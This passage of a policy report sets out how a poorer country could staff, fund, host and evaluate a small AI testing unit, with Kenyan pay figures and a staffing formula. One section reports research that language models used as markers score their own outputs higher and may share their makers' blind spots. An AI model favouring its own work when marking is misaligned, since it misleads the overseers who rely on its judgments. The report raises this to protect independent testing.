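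A small agency would probably save the most by automating part of the marking of answers. Suppose it puts 300 health questions to five chatbots in four languages, which produces 6,000 answers. At three minutes each, doctors would need 300 hours to mark them. If a model marks them first and flags 900 as dangerous, the doctors could check those 900 and a random tenth of the other 5,100. Checking these 1,410 answers would take about 70 hours, saving more than three-quarters of the doctors' time.

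The random tenth lets the agency estimate how many dangerous answers the model missed. If the doctors find ten among those 510, the model has probably missed about 100 among the 5,100. The true figure could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 160 through chance alone. If eight of the ten are in Bemba, the agency should stop using the model to mark Bemba answers and return that work to the doctors.

The main weakness of automated testing for a poorer country is that models handle some local languages badly. A model that is poor at Bemba will give bad answers in Bemba and will also be bad at marking other models' answers. Automation therefore saves the most labour in English, where the agency has the least need to run its own tests.

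### Depending on the companies it oversees

The best models for marking answers and running tests come from the companies that an AI agency is supposed to check, and a model may favour its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Newer models may do this less, but two models from one company may still share a blind spot, so that the one marking a chatbot's answers accepts the same errors the chatbot makes.

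The company also controls the tool. It can raise the price, withdraw the model or replace it with a version that marks more leniently, and the agency could then no longer compare its results from year to year. Dias says access to closed models can already cost thousands of dollars. If the agency sends a hospital's records to the model, it may also be giving the company patients' data.

An agency can reduce these risks cheaply by using one company's model to mark another's, and by repeating part of the marking with an openly available model kept on its own computer, where nobody else can change it. An agency without a powerful enough computer might share one. Sharma and Munga note that South Africa's national centre for high-performance computing also serves researchers elsewhere in southern Africa. An agent that looks for faults in a hospital system should work on a copy, because it could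 alter real records by mistake.

An agency still needs a person to sign the finding, even when it shares, borrows or automates other work. A company that loses a contract will ask why the agency called an answer dangerous. A doctor can explain the reason to a court or a minister, but the agency would have a weak defence if it could only cite another company's model.

### What outside money pays for

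Most governments with thin technical capacity will need outside money as well as outside tests. In *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-building and Development in Africa*, Hickey describes rulers who built effective agencies in alliance with senior officials and often with international support.

That support seems to have influenced which parts of the state grew strong. The effective agencies that Hickey could study were mostly economic ones, which foreign lenders care about most. Rulers wanted them too, so outside money can't be the whole explanation. But no lender insisted on a good veterinary service for farmers or a good drug inspectorate for patients. An AI agency could develop just as unevenly. A foreign government may pay for tests of cyberattacks that threaten its own banks, a health foundation may pay for tests of medical chatbots, and an AI company may pay to train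 officials to use its products, but none of them has much reason to pay for an inspection of the police's facial recognition.

Outside money is also unreliable. WHO's medicines department relies partly on foundations, governments and global health funds. After the aid cuts of 2025, it lost 35 experienced staff, which its director called a considerable loss of knowledge. In African aviation, Konzali and colleagues found that donors mainly paid for workshops, training and equipment rather than running costs. A new AI agency funded this way could easily end up with training courses but no permanent staff.

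Money from a regulated company is the hardest to accept safely. One of the aviation bodies gets most of its funds from the air navigation provider it oversees. This funding has kept the body working, and others in its field now use it as a reference, but Konzali and colleagues think the arrangement can't last. They recommend gradually replacing the provider's money with charges for the body's own services. An AI company could gain similar influence through free model access, donated computing or an engineer on loan, all of which it could easily withdraw after a bad result.

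Outside money is safest when spent on things that remain useful after it stops. A foundation could pay doctors to write and check 3,000 questions in local languages, which the agency would still have if the grant ended. But if a donor pays the salaries of eight of an agency's twelve specialists and leaves after three years, the government must suddenly triple its own spending on them or lose two-thirds of the team. The government could avoid this by agreeing at the start to take over two or three of the eight salaries each year.

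Companies that want to contribute could pay into a fund that the treasury controls, without getting any say in which products the agency tests. The agency should publicly disclose every gift, including free access to models, and pay the ordinary price for any model it is testing. It should use its own budget for work that no donor wants to fund, since otherwise its funders will decide which dangers it looks for.

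## What could a government do with twenty specialist posts?

Suppose a lower-middle-income country buys its AI systems from abroad and has few people who can test them. Its finance minister, tired of paying for software that doesn't work, agrees to fund twenty specialist posts from the ordinary budget. The design below is inferred from the record of effective agencies and the first AI institutes, and no government has tried it. Most of the pay and staffing figures come from Kenya.

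### Choosing a host

Governments mostly give AI work to bodies they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI in places with no frontier developer. About four in five existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. This is better evidence of what governments find convenient than of what works. But new bodies have tended to start without enforcement powers. Of the 31 that are specific to AI, only four can enforce anything, and one of those is still only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

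The country could put its specialists in a strong existing body, in its data protection authority or in a new agency:

| Host | Pay rules | Protection | Access | Loss of focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Has its own income to pay salaries | Usually the best available | Strong over banks, none over hospitals | High if banks get into trouble |
| Communications regulator | Varies, and ministries may have a say | Weak if ministries sit on the board | Strong over phone and internet companies | Moderate |
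| Data protection authority | Often close to civil service pay | Sometimes a fixed term for its head | Any firm or ministry that uses personal data | High, because complaints pile up |
| New agency | Whatever its founding law allows | Only its law and its sponsor | None until parliament grants it | Low |

Kenya's central bank earned KSh 68.6 billion (about $530 million) in interest in 2024/25, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Licence fees and penalties from banks and exchange bureaus brought in less than KSh 0.5 billion, so the central bank has little financial reason to go easy on the firms it supervises.

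Banks also tend to follow their supervisor's guidance. Schwab and colleagues examined five documents on AI in financial services. None created a legal duty, but the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable because the regulators that issued them already had powers over the firms. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence.

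Kenya's communications regulator has a cyber security directorate, so AI testers would have capable colleagues there. But the top civil servants of the communications, finance and interior ministries sit on its board, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Communications Authority of Kenya* (2026). Its director general used to run the president's communications service. Testers about to fail an interior ministry system would have reason to worry about interference, though neither fact proves that it happens.

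Data protection authorities can regulate both companies and ministries, and some have already acted on AI. In 2023 Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises, and Senegal's refused to let an employer monitor staff with facial recognition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But these authorities' powers cover only personal data, and a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose without misusing anybody's data. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes seven African governments revising their data protection laws, partly to cover more of what AI does.

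Data protection authorities also have plenty to do already. European authorities were struggling with a backlog of complaints while the EU was still debating its AI Act, according to MLex's *Fragmented AI oversight looms in EU as governments plan their own regulators*. A Chilean bill would give AI enforcement to a data protection agency that was due to open only in late 2026. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, warn that the agency has no specialists in product safety or in assessing AI systems.

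A new agency would have one purpose and no backlog. The campaign group Data Privacy Brasil considers a separate, independent agency ideal for Brazil. But a new agency can take years to start, and existing regulators may oppose it. Rwanda's Responsible AI Office is still not operating, according to Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. Brazil's data protection authority objected that a separate AI regulator would duplicate its work, and legislators then gave the authority the leading role.

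The central bank looks like the best first host for this country, though not by a wide margin. Its governor would employ the specialists, and the treasury would pay for their work outside banking. A written mandate would reserve two-thirds of their time for this non-banking work, and the unit would publish how it spent its hours. If the law confines the central bank to financial matters, the data protection authority is the next choice, provided it has already ruled against a large company or a ministry.

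### Start with one clinic chatbot

In its first year, the unit should only test the chatbot that the health ministry is about to buy, which tells clinic patients how urgent their symptoms are. Eight specialists should test it in the two main local languages before the ministry signs the contract, along with the free chatbots that patients already use, so that the finance minister knows whether the product is worth the money.

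*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the new AI institutions barely examine systems like this, including those that decide who gets welfare, healthcare or farm credit. Dias advises governments to assess AI risks across the country first and use the results to choose what to check. A full assessment could take eight people most of the year, so the unit should instead spend a month asking ministries what AI they use and plan to buy. Dias also recommends checking how an organisation manages its AI, which is cheaper than testing the AI itself. The unit could ask each clinic who would switch the chatbot off if it became dangerous, and whether that person knows how.

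The unit would take on further duties only after it had managed the earlier ones:

| Year | Posts | Duties | Before adding more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | Test the clinic chatbot and the free ones, and publish the results | The health ministry has answered every finding |
| Three | 14 | Check all large AI purchases, test lending software for bank supervisors, and collect incident reports | Most checks finish before the contract deadline |
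| Five | 20 | Join sector regulators on inspections, and draft passing scores for purchases | Parliament considers legal powers to demand information |

The number of posts grows by three a year. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, about 45% of the unit would be newcomers in year two. Filling all twenty posts in year two would raise that share to 70%, and similarly rapid growth helped weaken China's salt service.

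The unit should collect the year-three incident reports through channels that hospitals and banks already use, because Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, told firms to use their existing suspicious activity reports when generative AI or a deepfake raised the suspicion. A health ministry could add a question about AI to the form hospitals use to report patient injuries.

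Schwab and colleagues also found no body whose job was to combine reports from different companies and sectors. A unit that received reports from clinics, banks and welfare offices could notice that the same model had failed in all three. For cyberattacks and other severe dangers, it would rely on foreign tests. It would not issue fines in its first five years, because sector regulators can already do that.

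### How many of the twenty posts will be filled?

By year five the government pays for twenty specialists, but some posts will be empty because people leave. Suppose a quarter of the staff leave each year. If F posts are filled, the unit loses 0.25 × F people a year. Each departure leaves a post empty for as long as hiring takes, so the average number of empty posts is 0.25 × F × the hiring time in years. Filled and empty posts add up to twenty, which gives:

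filled posts = 20 ÷ (1 + annual leaving rate × hiring time in years)

If hiring takes nine months, this is 20 ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 16.8, so about three posts are empty on average. If it takes one month, 19.6 posts are filled and fewer than one is empty. The table gives the average number of empty posts for other cases:

| Hiring time | 15% leave each year | 25% leave | 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
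| 1 month | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 18 months | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Cutting the hiring time from nine months to one keeps an average of 2.75 more of the twenty posts filled. If checking a purchase takes one person six months, the unit could do five or six more checks a year without adding posts. Cutting annual departures from 25% to 15% while hiring still takes nine months adds only about one person. Lower turnover also keeps experience in the unit, a benefit the formula does not include, but faster hiring is probably the cheaper first step.

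To hire that fast, the unit would need approval for each type of post in advance, as the Civil Service Commission gave Britain's AISI. It would also need to run a work test every few months and keep a list of people who have passed. Notice periods help too, because if staff give three months' notice and the unit starts its search that day, a nine-month process leaves the post empty for only six.

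The formula assumes that every search finds somebody and that the money is always there, so real agencies can have many more vacancies than it predicts. Kenya's small National Communications Secretariat had 18 staff for 26 approved posts, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025. With the same share of vacancies, six of the twenty specialist posts would be empty. If 25% of staff left each year, hiring would have to take about 21 months to cause that many vacancies, so some of the Secretariat's posts may have been empty for lack of money.

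### What the team would cost

Twenty posts are enough for a director, a deputy and six groups of three, each with one senior specialist and two others. The groups would cover model testing, cybersecurity, data analysis, health, local languages, and law and purchasing.

Three job adverts from Kenya's judiciary are a reasonable guide to what the public sector pays experienced computing staff:

- The Judicial Service Commission's *ICT Officer I, ICT Security (JSG 5)* (2026) offers KSh 181,464 to 260,126 a month.
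- Its *Senior ICT Officer, Data Centre Services (JSG 4)* (2026) offers KSh 235,904 to 338,164.
- Its *Assistant Director, ICT (Security) (JSG 3)* (2026) offers KSh 306,675 to 439,613.

All three are gross salaries. The estimate below uses the middle of each range and an exchange rate of KSh 129 to the dollar. The director and deputy are on the highest grade. The supplement is 80%, roughly what Britain added for AISI's head of cyber. The nine technical specialists are those in testing, cybersecurity and data analysis.

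| Arrangement | Payroll per year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| No supplement | KSh 61.4 million | $476,000 |
| Supplement for the nine technical specialists | KSh 82.4 million | $639,000 |
| Supplement for all twenty | KSh 110.5 million | $857,000 |

Without a supplement, a junior tester would earn about $20,500 a year, or a third of the $60,000 remote salary in the earlier example. The supplement would raise her pay to about $37,000, or 62% of that salary. She might still leave, but she would have less reason to. Limiting the supplement to the nine people whom foreign companies are most likely to hire saves about $218,000 a year.

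Pensions, medical cover and other staff costs add about 36% to wages at Kenya's central bank. At that rate, the middle option would cost around $870,000, which is less than 2% of what the bank spends on its own employees.

Hiring the specialists at too low a grade could harm the plan more than the lack of a supplement. In 2026 one Kenyan agency offered a new ICT officer, whose duties include repairing computers, basic pay of KSh 44,000 to 78,920 a month, according to CampusBiz's *ICT Officer at National Council for Population and Development* (2026). If a ministry put its AI testers on this grade, few qualified people would apply.

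A data protection authority doesn't have to pay badly either. Kenyans.co.ke reported that older adverts from Kenya's authority offered an assistant data commissioner KSh 183,570 to 248,014 a month, close to the judiciary's pay for a security officer. One senior administrator's post came with basic pay of KSh 251,121 to 326,458, plus KSh 80,000 for housing and travel (Kenyans.co.ke's *Gov't Announces Jobs With up to Ksh326K Salary*).

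The finance minister will need a legal way to pay the supplement. Kenya Law's *(Remuneration and Benefits of State and Public Officers) Regulations* offer one, because they require the country's pay commission to hold special pay reviews to attract and keep people with scarce skills. *SRC approves new civil service salaries and leave allowances for 2025/2026* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that the commission also merged several civil service allowances into a "salary market adjustment" in December 2025, but that general change won't help a ministry compete for engineers in particular.

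### Protections with and without a new law

Of the four kinds of protection, this unit starts with only a sponsor, and finance ministers lose their jobs. Parliament is most likely to agree to the others before the unit has embarrassed anyone, so the government should ask for them at the start. A short law could set five rules:

- The director serves one six-year term, and an independent commission runs the search. Kenya's data protection commissioner has such a term, and its Public Service Commission began looking for her successor in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).
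- The deputy takes over automatically if the director leaves.
- The unit chooses its own staff by a work test, with an outside examiner who can veto anyone who fails.
- The unit publishes each result thirty days after sending it to the ministry. If anyone blocks a result, the unit lists the test and the written reason.
- No ministry signs a large AI contract until it has the test result. The minister can still buy a product that failed, but has to explain why in writing.

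A director limited to a single term doesn't have to please anyone to win a second one. The limit also creates a vacancy on a known date, so the commission should start looking for a successor early.

If parliament refuses, the finance minister could put the last rule into the government's purchasing instructions, which usually needs only a signature. Schwab and colleagues describe something similar in Japan, where suppliers follow government guidance on buying AI because they want contracts, even though it creates no legal duty. Suppliers elsewhere may not follow guidance as readily, so each contract should give the unit access to the product and permission to publish what it finds. The central bank's board could adopt the hiring and publication rules for its own staff. The unit could also leave copies of its questions and methods with a university.

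A new finance minister could quickly cancel the purchasing instruction. Contracts already signed with suppliers and staff would last longer, perhaps long enough for the new minister to find the unit useful. If the current minister refuses to sign the instruction, the government should not open the unit, because ministries would be free to ignore it from the start.

### Tests after two years

After two years, the government should look for more evidence of progress than a website and some foreign visitors. International scores may not help much. Prabhakar and colleagues say their framework rates policies as written and does not estimate whether anyone enforces them.

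Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, make a related criticism of the assessments donors use to plan cybersecurity spending. A country can score well because it has a data protection law, even if a domestic worker filmed by a smart camera doesn't know where to complain. Their fieldwork was in Jordanian homes, but the same problem could easily arise in a Zambian clinic. They propose adding a few cheap measures of what reaches ordinary people.

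An outside reviewer, perhaps the auditor general with an engineer from a foreign institute, could apply these tests:

| What to check | Evidence of function | Form without function |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Ministries changed or cancelled at least three purchases because of a finding | Ministries thank the unit and sign anyway |
| Courage | The unit published a bad result for a system that a minister wanted | Only products without a friend in government fail |
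| Skill | Testers found most of the faults that the reviewer had planted in a trial product | Every product passes |
| Repeatability | Another institute ran one of the tests and got a similar result | Nobody outside can repeat the work |
| Reach | Most of 100 randomly chosen clinic nurses know how to report a dangerous answer | There is a reporting page that few people have heard of |
| Staff | At least eight of the eleven posts are filled | Managers fill their posts while testers' desks stay empty |

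The exact thresholds are judgement calls, but the government should publish them before the unit starts work. Otherwise, a minister who dislikes a finding could invent a standard that the unit fails. The staffing threshold is lenient, since a nine-month hiring process would leave about nine of the eleven posts filled.

The unit should stay at eight or ten people if it does good work but the government buys only five or six AI systems a year. It should shrink if it cannot fill half its posts for a year, because the money would be more useful elsewhere. The government should close it if ministries have ignored every finding, or if officials have blocked unwelcome results and parliament has done nothing. A compliant unit can do more harm than no unit, because ministers will cite its approval when they buy a bad product.

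An automatic closing date would be a mistake. It would force weak units to justify themselves, but it would also let an opponent close a good one by doing nothing. If the unit does close, its questions should stay public, and its staff should move to regulators that can use their skills.

### The case for building no agency

The government could instead train its existing regulators without creating a new agency. IEP@BU's *Which Governance for AI?* argues that countries don't usually create an authority for a single technology, and that each existing regulator knows its own field. A bank supervisor, for example, already understands lending, which a new AI specialist would have to learn. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT under the law it already enforced.

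Sector regulators can also move quickly. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency recommended it, although companies resisted at first. Industry can also do some of the drafting. In South Africa, the banking association wrote a code of conduct on personal data that the regulator then issued, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. This plan creates no new institute that could end up empty or that the next president could close.

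The main weakness of training existing regulators is that each covers only its own sector. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions on general-purpose AI in rules for single sectors. Only four concerned evaluating the model itself, and a regulator could enforce none of those four. Half of the twenty jurisdictions had no such rules, and the rest had more for finance than for health. If nobody supervises the welfare ministry, training existing regulators will leave its fraud-detection software unchecked.

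Staffing is the other difficulty. Dividing twenty posts among five regulators would give each of them four, and all five would compete for the same few engineers. A course can usefully teach a bank inspector to question a lender about its software, but it probably won't teach the inspector to design a test that shows whether the software rejects market traders unfairly.

The two plans are more similar than they seem. Saverino and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a central group of experts supports regulators that know their own sectors. The central bank unit would work this way, because it would test products and leave the decisions to others. Each regulator would still need at least one trained official who can understand the test results and act on them.

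Training alone is the better plan where no powerful minister wants the results, where the government can find only three or four people able to test a system, or where nearly all the harm is in one sector that already has a strong regulator. If the worst problem is unfair lending, for example, the government should give the engineers to the bank supervisors and deal with the clinic chatbot later.
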